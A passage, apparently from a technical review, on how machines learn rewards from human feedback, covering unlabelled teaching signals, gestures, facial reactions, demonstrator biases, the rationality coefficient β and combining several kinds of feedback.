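Here d is the distance between the two actions, m is how often the trainer rewards the preferred action, and σ measures the trainer's tolerance. The chance of punishment rises with distance in a similar way, and otherwise the trainer stays silent. With m = 0.9 and σ = 1, a trainer rewards the preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time and an action two steps away 12% of the time. A more tolerant trainer with σ = 2 would reward the actions one and two steps away 79% and 55% of the time. A learner that assumed a single right action could mistake this tolerance for carelessness.

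The algorithm estimates the trainer's preferred actions by expectation maximisation, allowing for every possible value of m, and then adjusts σ to fit the pattern of feedback. He and colleagues recruited 40 people to train a virtual dog to catch a rat. The dog could run to any of six points along an edge of the screen, and it was more likely to catch the rat at points closer to it. In a second experiment, the system learned people's lighting preferences. He and colleagues report that their algorithm outperformed I-SABL. The approach requires actions that lie on a scale, such as positions or levels of brightness, so it couldn't be used to judge how close a wrong word in a sentence was to the right one unless someone first defined a distance between words.

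### Starting from a few known words

All the learners described so far are programmed to treat a particular button as approval. People at home or at work may prefer to teach in their own way. *Robot Learning from Unlabelled Teaching Signals* lists different languages, words, interjections and gestures among the signals they might choose. A designer could fix a vocabulary in advance, but then users would have to learn it.

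In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011) used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate three things at once: the task, how the teacher gives feedback, and the meaning of unfamiliar words. *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Lopes, describes a scenario in which a robot has to find out which object to pick up and where to take it. The robot can move in four directions, pick things up and put them down. It already knows eight of the teacher's 16 signs, but it doesn't know whether the teacher is judging its last action or naming the action it should take.

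The meaning the robot gives a new word depends on what it assumes about the task and the way the teacher gives feedback. Suppose the robot picks up the second of two objects and the teacher says "AgarraVer", which the robot has never heard. If the task is to move the first object and the teacher responds by naming the right action, the word means "pick up the first object". If the teacher is judging actions instead, the word means "wrong". Under a different task, it might mean "right". The robot keeps these possibilities open and checks which combination of task, feedback style and word meaning continues to fit. The eight known signs give it evidence about the task that doesn't depend on any guess about the new words.

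In simulations, the system learned the task from noisy and ambiguous feedback, and it needed less training when it chose actions that would resolve its uncertainty. The three problems can therefore be solved together, at least with a small set of tasks and signs, but the simulations don't show how the system would cope with real teachers, who may use the same word in several ways.

### Choosing the task that makes the signals consistent

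By 2013, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer had removed the need for signals whose meanings the learner already knew. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues developed a more robust version of this method in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014). The learner starts with a list of possible tasks. It knows that the user will judge each action as correct or incorrect, and that the user's signals for the two judgements will differ consistently, but it doesn't know which signals go with which judgement.

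For each candidate task, the learner works out which of its past actions would have been correct and labels the user's signals "correct" or "incorrect" to match. Similar signals mostly get the same label under the true task but more mixed labels under a false one. To measure this, the learner sets one signal aside, uses the others to estimate what "correct" and "incorrect" signals look like, and checks how well this estimate predicts the label of the one set aside. It repeats this for every signal and task, and prefers the task whose labels it predicts best.

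Grizou and colleagues illustrate the method with a T-shaped world. The user wants the robot to reach the left end of the T's top bar, but the robot knows only that the goal is at one end or the other. The user sends one signal, A, for correct moves and another, B, for incorrect moves.

| Robot's move | User's signal | Meaning if the goal is on the left | Meaning if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
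| Left along the bar | A | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the bar | B | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the stem | A | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | B | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the robot moves only left and right, it ends up with two mirror-image readings. Either the goal is on the left and A means "correct", or the goal is on the right and A means "incorrect". Because of the same reversal symmetry, the robot can't tell which reading is right by repeating these moves.

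Moves up and down the stem, by contrast, show that A means "correct", because going up is right wherever the goal is, but they don't show which end the user wants. When the robot makes all four moves, the only consistent reading is that A means "correct" and the goal is on the left. If the goal were on the right, A would mean "correct" after upward moves and "incorrect" after leftward ones.

The example also shows why a learner that doesn't know what the signals mean has to choose its actions differently. If the robot already understood A and B, it should go straight to the bar, where the two tasks require different moves. A robot that did the same without understanding the signals could stay on the bar forever. Grizou and colleagues therefore have the learner choose actions for which the candidate tasks, each with its own interpretation of the signals, lead to different predictions of the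 user's next signal. In simulations on a grid of 25 squares, this worked better than considering only uncertainty about the task. Always pursuing the most likely goal worked worst because it rarely produced the evidence needed to rule out the others.

In most settings, including this grid, no action is correct under every possible task or wrong under every possible task. The method can still work because many tasks have many correct and wrong actions in common. For instance, staying still on a particular square is correct only if that square is the goal, so it is wrong under 24 of the 25 tasks. If the list contained pairs of tasks in which every action was correct under one and wrong under the other, nothing the robot did could rule out the mirror-image readings.

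The method's strongest assumption is that the robot has a limited set of candidate tasks and that the user's task is among them. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, states this explicitly. If the true task were missing, the learner could choose another because its labels happened to be the most consistent, and it would then misinterpret the signals as well.

### Interfaces that calibrate themselves

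*Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (Grizou, 2022) uses a PIN keypad to illustrate an interface that adapts to how the user chooses to use it. A simplified keypad shows how small the drawback of this freedom can be. Suppose that in each round the keypad colours every digit yellow or grey at random, and the user presses one of two buttons to report the colour of the digit they have in mind. The user decides privately which button means yellow.

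If the buttons' meanings were known in advance, the keypad could rule out every digit whose colour didn't match the user's report, and a wrong digit would survive n rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ. When the meanings are unknown, a wrong digit also survives if its colour has been the opposite of the right digit's in every round, which doubles the probability to 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The user therefore needs only one extra press to reach the same certainty. With more buttons, or with buttons that users sometimes press by mistake, the user would need more extra presses.

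Brain signals are much harder to interpret. When people see a device make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. A computer can treat this response as a judgement of "incorrect", but the response differs between people. Users therefore normally spend 30 to 40 minutes watching a device make right and wrong moves while the system learns to recognise their signals, and they can't control anything during this time.

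Grizou and colleagues tested whether their method could skip this stage, using brain signals from an earlier experiment. A simulated agent moved around the grid of 25 squares, and after each move the learner received a recorded brain response to a correct or incorrect movement. The learner had to identify the goal and learn to interpret the signals at the same time. For comparison, other learners first received 200, 300 or 400 labelled examples and then used what they had learned without updating it.

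In one run with signals that a trained classifier could interpret correctly about 80% of the time, the self-calibrating learner identified its first goal after 85 steps and its second after 134, before the learner with 400 calibration examples had begun. Once the self-calibrating learner is confident about a goal, it can label all the signals received so far, and those labels help it identify the next goal. With the clearest signals, which a classifier could interpret correctly at least 90% of the time, it completed about 20 goals in 500 steps.

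The self-calibrating learner also made fewer errors. The first goal it settled on was always correct, whereas the calibrated learners' first goal was correct 53–57% of the time with signals of 80–90% accuracy and 73–76% of the time with clearer signals. A learner with only 200 calibration examples correctly completed about as many goals in 500 steps as the self-calibrating learner, but it also reached many wrong ones.

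Some of this difference is probably due to the choice of comparison systems. The calibrated learners couldn't improve after calibration, even though each completed goal would have provided new labels. The study didn't include a system that calibrated briefly and then kept updating, which might have done much better.

The method also needs reasonably clear signals. With artificial signals that a classifier could interpret correctly less than 60% of the time, the learner couldn't identify its first goal with confidence within 500 steps. The learner accepts a goal when that goal scores at least nine times as high as every rival. If it already knew how to interpret the signals, and two goals disagreed about every move, it would need about three signals on average to reach odds of 9 to 1 at 80% accuracy, but about 110 at 55%. The real number is much higher because neighbouring goals agree about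 most moves and the learner also has to work out what the signals mean. Varying the number of measurements in each signal from 2 to 30 had only a slight effect.

Recorded signals can't react to what the agent does. Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that a user's brain signals may change with the length of the session and the number of errors the agent makes, and that people may adapt to a machine that doesn't seem to understand them. The group had also tested an earlier version of the method in live experiments. In *We are our choices*, Grizou describes a demonstration in which a robot identified the arrangement of cubes that a user had in mind. But the method still assumes that each signal keeps its meaning, and the experiments in which praise depended on progress give reason to doubt that.

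Grizou and colleagues describe a different way to avoid calibrating a brain interface, which Kindermans and colleagues used in a system for spelling words. Parts of a display flash, and the user's brain responds distinctively when a flash includes the letter the user wants. The system knows that only one flash in six does, so it can rule out the reversed reading of the brain signals, which would require five flashes in six to include the letter. A robot learning a new task can't rely on such a proportion, because it doesn't know in advance how often it will be right.

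Grizou argued in a 2023 conference talk, *Aiming for internal consistency, the 4th pillar of interactive learning*, that researchers had not yet fully explored this kind of system.

### Gestures that get their meaning from praise

A robot can also use signals it understands to learn what other signals mean. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) tested this on a real robot in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*. The robot already knew that a nod meant "correct" and a shake of the head meant "wrong". The teacher could also use hand gestures to indicate what to do next, and the robot had to learn which action each gesture meant.

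When the robot receives feedback on an action, it updates its preference for that action in the current situation and makes the same update to its interpretation of the gesture that goes with the situation. Suppose the teacher points left in 12 different places, and the robot gets a nod in several of them after turning left. It learns to associate the gesture with turning left, and can then turn left in the remaining places without trying anything else first. The robot follows a gesture when it is more certain of its interpretation of the gesture than of what it has learned about the current situation.

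Learning what a teacher's gestures mean leaves a robot with fewer values to estimate when many situations call for the same few actions. With 100 situations and eight actions, a robot that learns from feedback alone has to estimate 800 preferences. If the teacher uses one gesture for each action, the robot has to link each of the 100 situations to a gesture and estimate 64 preferences, one for each pairing of gesture and action, for a total of 164 values.

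Najar and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated sessions in each of two tasks, sorting objects and navigating a maze. The table shows how many steps were enough for the robot to learn the task in 99% of sessions, and the most teaching signals it needed in any session.

| Task | Steps with feedback only | Steps with feedback and gestures | Signals with feedback only | Signals with feedback and gestures |
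|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects | 503 | 103 | 563 | 159 |
| Maze | 393 | 39 | 568 | 227 |

The gestures also made the robot less sensitive to mistaken feedback. When 30% of the feedback was wrong, learning to sort objects took the robot up to 4,065 steps without gestures, but only 643 with them. When half the feedback was wrong, it contained no information, and gestures couldn't help. Mistaken gestures were more harmful than mistaken feedback. When half the gestures were wrong, the robot learned more slowly than it would have without gestures.

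A fixed reward can lead a robot to misinterpret a teacher's gestures. In some simulations, the robot received no nods or shakes and learned only from a reward for reaching the end of the maze. Many places in the maze had two equally good directions. If the teacher signalled "north" where the robot had already learned that east worked, the robot could conclude that the gesture meant "east". When the teacher gave gestures in only half of the places, the robot needed up to 67,000 steps, compared with 25,000 without gestures. In a maze with only one best direction in each place, gestures always helped. Adding the teacher's feedback also solved the problem, because the teacher could reject the robot's interpretation.

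In the test with a real robot, the arm sorted objects on a table. It learned a simple version of the task within 17 minutes with gestures, and within 36 minutes without them. On a version with more possible situations, it learned within 24 minutes with gestures, but hadn't fully learned after an hour without them. These results come from only 16 sessions, and the teacher in all of them was Najar, who had designed the system and so would know to use one gesture per action consistently. A screen also showed the gesture the robot had linked to the current situation, so the teacher needed to gesture only when it was missing or wrong.

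The experiments compare sessions with unfamiliar gestures to sessions with no gestures. They show that the gestures were worth using, but not how much time the robot lost by having to learn what they meant. A third group of sessions, in which the robot knew the gestures from the start, would have measured that.

### Reactions on people's faces

People also react when they aren't trying to teach. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate rewards from facial expressions and head movements. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, so they recorded people's reactions to events whose value was already known instead of assigning meanings by hand.

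Seventeen people watched a computer-controlled taxi drive around a map. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers told them that a camera would record their reactions, but not that a machine would learn from them. A neural network then learned to predict the known reward for each event from a short stretch of video of the participants around that event.

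Six of the researchers first attempted the task themselves to find out whether the faces contained enough information. They watched the recordings beside a replay that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. They measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. They scored 0.21 on average, and only the best of them, at 0.57, did clearly better than chance. The network also ranked the objects better than chance when given new recordings of the people it had learned from.

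In a live test, 10 new people watched a taxi that used their facial expressions to update its estimate of the rewards as it drove. The taxi earned more than a randomly driving one in nine of the 10 sessions, and in seven the most probable estimate at the end led to the best behaviour. The network could therefore interpret the reactions of people it had not been trained on, though 10 short sessions are too few to show how reliably.

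Cui and colleagues also applied the network to people watching a robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin. When they averaged the scores over viewers, the ranking of eight performances agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70). However, these viewers had also supplied training data, and averaging many people's reactions is easier than interpreting one person's.

All the participants were watching attentively and had money at stake. In a kitchen or an office, someone might frown at an email while the robot is doing well, so the system would first have to determine what the frown was about. People who know a machine is monitoring them may also change their expressions to influence it.

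The EMPATHIC experiments used the same interpretation of facial expressions for everyone. The taxi would therefore learn the wrong thing from a person who smiles when annoyed, however long that person watched. Cui and colleagues expect that training on a particular user's reactions would work better, and it might also protect people whose groups are rare in the training data. But each user would first have to watch events with known rewards, the kind of calibration session that Grizou and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

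## Experiments with demonstrations and mixed kinds of feedback

Two people who want the same outcome may demonstrate a task differently because one makes more random mistakes, plans badly in some consistent way, or performs the task to teach the machine rather than just to complete it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually accounts only for random mistakes, through the rationality coefficient β.

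*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that models only random errors can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

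### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues extend their treatment of demonstrations and comparisons as noisily rational choices to several other kinds of feedback. Their model has three ingredients. The choice set lists everything the person could have done. The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path but not a shove. The third ingredient is β. The probability that the person chooses option c is

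P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set.

| Feedback | What the person could have done | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two paths | The chosen path |
| Demonstration | Show any possible path | The path shown |
| Correction | Push the robot by any amount in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
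| Switching off | Switch the robot off or leave it on | Staying put, or carrying on as planned |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach a goal worth 4, and it doesn't know whether the penalty for crossing is 2 or 6. Carrying on is worth either 2 or −2, and staying put is worth 0. At β = 1, the owner switches the robot off 12% of the time if the penalty is 2 and 88% of the time if it is 6, so switching it off favors the higher penalty by about 7 to 1. Now suppose the owner also prefers a detour worth 3 to the path across the rug. The owner would make that choice 73% of the time if the penalty is 2 and 99% of the time if it is 6. If the two choices are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities, and the odds rise to about 10 to 1. Each kind of feedback can have its own β.

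Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that people settle for good enough options, so their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the formula gives the most random one, which adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

The choice set is the riskiest component because the learner usually has to guess which options the person considered. For example, an owner who doesn't know that the robot responds to pushes would not have considered correcting it that way.

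### When the kind of feedback is itself a clue

If a person can either push a robot or switch it off, which one they choose is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, favouring kinds that tend to lead to better behaviour, and then picks a particular response of that kind. A separate coefficient, β₀, describes how closely the first choice follows the reward.

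An experiment tested the idea with a simulated person watching a robot cross a grid containing lava. In one layout, every possible push sent the robot through the lava, so the person switched it off. A robot that took the rejected pushes into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person pushed the robot although they could have switched it off, which showed that reaching the goal mattered. Robots that used this extra evidence behaved better in new environments, and their advantage grew with β₀.

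A person's choice between kinds of feedback is misleading evidence if they don't base it on the reward. When the simulated person chose at random, a robot that treated the choice as evidence about the reward did considerably worse than one that ignored it. Real people may choose out of habit, just as trainers have habits about silence. Someone who finds a robot arm heavy may always use the off switch, whatever the robot is doing. Jeon and colleagues recommend ignoring the choice for people who seem poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

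### Learning a demonstrator's biases

Designers can correct for a demonstrator's bias if they know about it, but Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and predict what the demonstrator would do. They then inferred an unknown reward by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward until the predicted actions matched the demonstrator's.

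Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a demonstrator's planner and reward can't both be learned without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. This assumption still allowed absurd explanations, and they tried two ways to rule those out. One version received the true rewards for some of the maps. The other started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

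The demonstrators were programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One planned perfectly and five had biases:

- Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. One of these gave in to temptation, and the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer route to avoid it.
- One looked only a few steps ahead.
- One was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and one was underconfident.

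Six more demonstrators had the same ways of planning but also made random mistakes. For each demonstrator, the learner received 8,000 examples, each giving the demonstrator's action for every square on a map. In the version with anchors, 7,000 of the examples came with their rewards.

The table shows how much reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is an average over six demonstrators.

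| Method | Demonstrators without random mistakes | Demonstrators with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Neural network that assumes random mistakes | 75% | 85% |
| Neural network that learns the bias, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Neural network that learns the bias, with no known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

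When demonstrators made no random mistakes, learning their biases worked no better than assuming they had none. Shah and colleagues suggest a reason: a biased demonstrator who still ends up at the best square shows where that square is, and a machine can get nearly the maximum reward by going there and staying. The exact planner did even better, because a neural network only approximates planning. Even for the perfect demonstrator, the exact planner reached 98%, while the networks that learned the demonstrator's planning reached 86% to 89%.

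Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of accuracy is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for the first column but not for the second, where the exact planner reached only 48%. An exact planner that assumed random mistakes would have been a fairer baseline for the second column, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Much of the apparent benefit of learning biases came from coping with random mistakes. Without known rewards, the learned model scored 86% on the demonstrators who made random mistakes, and the network that assumed such mistakes scored 85%. Learning a systematic bias helped most clearly with the two error-prone demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards. With some known rewards, the learned model scored about 99% on both, compared with 75% and 77% for the network that assumed only random mistakes.

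The method needed either the anchors or the perfect starting point. When Shah and colleagues trained the network and the rewards together from scratch, nothing in the data broke the reversal symmetry, and the score fell to 3%.

### Doing a task or teaching it

People may also change their demonstrations when they know somebody is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator, who just wants to get across, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic demonstrator, who wants to teach, always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement.

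Suppose the robot starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the grass is fine, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes a literal demonstrator, that probability falls to 33%. If it assumes a pedagogic one, the probability falls to zero. The pedagogic assumption therefore makes the robot certain, even though the person may have chosen the pavement at random. The literal assumption at worst leaves the robot less certain than it could have been.

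Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a teacher for a literal demonstrator never does worse than the opposite mistake, whatever the task. The proof compares three pairs, scored by how well the person and the robot do together:

1. If the robot is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because pedagogic people adapt their behaviour to help a literal robot.
2. If the person is literal, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its assumption is correct.

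A pedagogic person with a literal robot therefore scores at least as high as a literal person with a literal robot, and that pair scores at least as high as a literal person with a pedagogic robot. The argument holds only if people who try to teach do help and the robot has the right model of literal people.

To see whether the ranking holds for real people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 Mechanical Turk workers in 2016. The workers moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, each of which was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points, while the other also earned one for the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. The second group more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

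As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred rewards significantly less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from pedagogic people. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach. In simulations with programs that followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot had done better. Earlier researchers had chosen the model's settings to match human demonstrations, so it was not a crude model.

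Individual differences explain part of the reversal. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two styles from one action to the next. The pedagogic robot's accuracy was 97% when every simulated person was pedagogic half the time, the rate that best fitted the group as a whole. It was 90% when each simulated person had the rate that best fitted a real participant. Using one rate for everyone would therefore have hidden most of the loss of accuracy. Even this loss is too small to explain the result with real people, who must have departed from the model in other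 ways as well.

### Predicting behaviour is not the same as inferring the reward

The mixed model predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either pure model, but a robot using it inferred rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor can even be worse for inferring rewards. In their example, the learner assumes that two reward functions are equally common when one appears twice as often in the data. A cruder model of people's behaviour then infers rewards better than one that matches it exactly, because the cruder model's error compensates for the wrong assumption.

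In Shah and colleagues' experiments with a perfect demonstrator, the network trained from scratch predicted 72% of actions on new maps, but the rewards it inferred led to only 3% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted only 26% of actions but reached 98% of the maximum. High accuracy is hard to reach because many squares have several equally good moves. Still, a developer who picked the model that best predicted new behaviour would have picked the network, whose reward function was nearly useless.

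### A different β for each kind of feedback

A person may give one kind of feedback reliably and another unreliably. For example, steering a robot over slippery ground is harder than saying which of two finished routes is better. Many systems nevertheless use the same fixed value of β, such as 1, for every kind of feedback.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much this harms reward learning. To calibrate β, they gave simulated people four known reward functions to follow, collected five pieces of feedback for each, and chose the value that made this feedback most probable. The learner then had to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. The task was to cross a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the reward depended on the colours.

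A learner with a fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true value. The default of 1 did much worse when people were less reliable than it implied, but only slightly worse when they were more reliable. Overestimating β is dangerous because the learner treats mistakes as stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a person accidentally picks the worse of two paths whose rewards differ by 2, and the learner is comparing the true reward function with its opposite. At an assumed β of 1, the mistake favors the opposite by about 7 to 1. At an assumed β of 5, it favors the opposite by about 22,000 to 1. A person who never makes mistakes doesn't cause this problem, because no reward function fits their choices better than the true one as β grows. Assuming too low a β for such a person only makes the learner cautious.

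Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β does no harm if the learner has unlimited data and can compensate by rescaling the reward. This proof does not cover Ghosal and colleagues' learner, which had five pieces of feedback and considered only reward functions of a fixed overall size.

Fitting β can also reduce the effect of systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who undervalued later rewards and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the learned reward leads to the best possible behaviour and 1 means it leads to behaviour no better than random. Average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of both biases, with margins of error of about 0.1. For demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, fitting β gave no improvement, and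 the best value for one reward function was often wrong for another.

A user's optimism can help the learner, provided that the learner recognises it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person near a hole who could go for either of two rewards, worth 1 and 4. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one it is.

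Reliability also affects which kind of feedback a system should request. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues that treated every answer as correct, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, even if β is the same for both. A demonstrator chooses from all possible paths, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can offer just two paths that reveal a lot.

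Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to handle. The researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

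The same procedure could give every user a separate β for each kind of feedback. But users would first have to adopt someone else's goal for a while, as in the driving calibration tasks described earlier. Ghosal and colleagues point out that this may be difficult in many settings.

### How errors in the model carry over to the reward

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary designs the bias. But they also prove that, under additional assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. They support these results with experiments on discrete and continuous control tasks, using simulated and human data.

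A choice between two options shows how both can be true. At β = 1, a learner infers a reward difference of ln(p / (1 − p)) from the probability p that the person picks the better option. Suppose the person has a bias that the learner doesn't know about, which raises p from 99.9% to 99.99%. The learner then infers a difference of 9.2 instead of 6.9, and a bias of the same size can change the result even more as p gets closer to 100%. If p stays between 10% and 90%, however, a bias of one percentage point changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.11. Obvious choices already reveal little about the size of a preference, and the reward differences inferred from them are also the most sensitive to an unknown bias.

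Hong and Bhatia's upper limit on the error is compatible with Milli and Dragan's finding that a more accurate model of people can give a worse reward. A better model lowers the limit, but the actual error can still rise as long as it stays below it.

### Combining kinds of feedback

A system that receives several kinds of feedback must decide how much weight to give each. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) studied six kinds in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description assigns a value to a group of similar situations and actions. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Each dataset contained 10,000 pieces of feedback.

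Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions usually led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. These results are weak evidence about which kind of feedback to request from people, because the simulated descriptions reported each group's average true reward more precisely than any human could.

Metz and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six reward models. The average did as well as the best single model in one running task, but no better than a typical single model in a walking task. They also tried giving more weight to predictions with lower uncertainty, again with mixed results. One difficulty is that separately trained reward models can have different units and zero points, so a model can have more influence on the average merely because its numbers are larger.

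*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) avoids this by learning a single reward function from all the feedback. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how the reward produces the signal. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and demonstrations follow the standard noisy model. A rating depends on which of several thresholds the reward exceeds after random error is added. A person who can stop the robot becomes more likely to do so as its recent mistakes add up.

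The learner could multiply these probabilities and apply Bayes' rule, as in the example with the rug, but the exact calculation is too slow for large problems. MAVRL instead uses variational inference, which searches a set of simpler distributions for the one closest to the exact result. For the reward of each action in each situation, a neural network gives a bell curve with a mean and a measure of uncertainty. Training adjusts the curves to make the feedback probable while keeping them close to a starting distribution.

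Developers therefore don't have to decide how many ratings one demonstration is worth. But the β values they assume still matter, because a higher β for comparisons makes each comparison count for more. Baur and colleagues note that the learner could infer such values as well. Developers also have to tune two settings that control the balance between training goals.

Baur and colleagues scored results so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the behaviour that training on the true reward produces. On one grid, MAVRL scored 100 with all four kinds of feedback, while averaging separately trained reward models scored 55. Combinations tended to do better than single kinds, but they had more feedback in total. When the researchers fixed the total, combinations matched or beat the best single kind on three control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, but on the three grids one informative kind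 often did better than a mixture.

They also tested what happens when the learner is wrong about how noisy the feedback is. On two of the grids, MAVRL kept at least 90% of its score when it misjudged the noise in comparisons, ratings or stops. When it misjudged the noise in demonstrations, it kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other. There, the demonstrators' β was a hundredth of the value the learner assumed, so it treated nearly random behaviour as expert. Other feedback can make up for some wrong assumptions, but overestimating a demonstrator is still a risk.

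Both studies use only simulated feedback, and they model differences between kinds of feedback but not between users. Metz and colleagues' simulated raters all divide the range of outcomes into the same ten equal bands, and MAVRL has one set of rating thresholds for everyone. If one person gave a 6 where another would give an 8, MAVRL would have to treat the difference as noise. Separate thresholds for each user would fit easily into its formula, but each user would have to supply enough ratings to estimate them. If tastes differed too, the offset symmetry would return.

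### What simulated teachers can test

With a simulated teacher, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure exactly how much error a particular wrong assumption causes. Failures are especially informative because a learner that can't recover the reward from feedback that follows its own assumptions has little chance with people. Shah and colleagues discovered the weakness of their neural planners by testing them on an unbiased demonstrator.

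Success is weaker evidence because, as in the simulations with I-SABL, the experimenter writes both the teacher's style and the learner's model of it. It may show only that the algorithm can work backwards from a rule it already has. Ghosal and colleagues and Baur and colleagues also tested mismatches between the two, but only ones they had thought of. Milli and Dragan found that a pedagogic robot beat a literal one with simulated teachers but lost its advantage with real ones, and they could only partly explain why.

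Simulated teachers can also give unlimited feedback. Shah and colleagues trained their learner on 8,000 complete plans from each demonstrator, whereas each participant in Ghosal and colleagues' study gave 50 responses. With only 50 responses, a flexible model of someone's biases could easily fit chance patterns, and a single fitted β might work better even though it describes people less fully.

The experiments with coloured tiles avoid some of these problems by assigning real people a known reward function. But people may pursue assigned points less carefully than their own goals, so a β fitted in the laboratory could be too low for the same person at home.

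## What records of individual annotators show

Many collections of human feedback record only which answer won or what score it received. Others keep an anonymous identifier for each rater, so researchers can check whether a person's habits carry over from one rating to the next. One of these is PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with several language models and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Most models of such records simplify by assuming either that people want the same thing, and estimating how each person gives feedback, or that people give feedback in the same way, and estimating what each person wants.

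### Correcting each rater's scale

Raj's method, PEBS, estimates how each person uses the scale. It takes a reward model trained on all participants' comparisons and fits the straight line described earlier to each person's scores. A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so PEBS uses partial pooling to pull each person's offset and slope towards the population's. It estimates the pooling weights from everyone's scores, an approach called empirical Bayes. PEBS does not change the reward model.

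Raj estimates that offsets in PRISM have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Individual scores typically differ from the fitted line by about 24 points, so a single score is weak evidence of anyone's style. For the 1,394 participants with at least six scores, Raj fitted each method to four fifths of a person's scores and used it to predict the rest.

| Method | Root-mean-square error, in points |
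|---|---|
| Predicted rewards without adjustment | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| PEBS | 23.3 |

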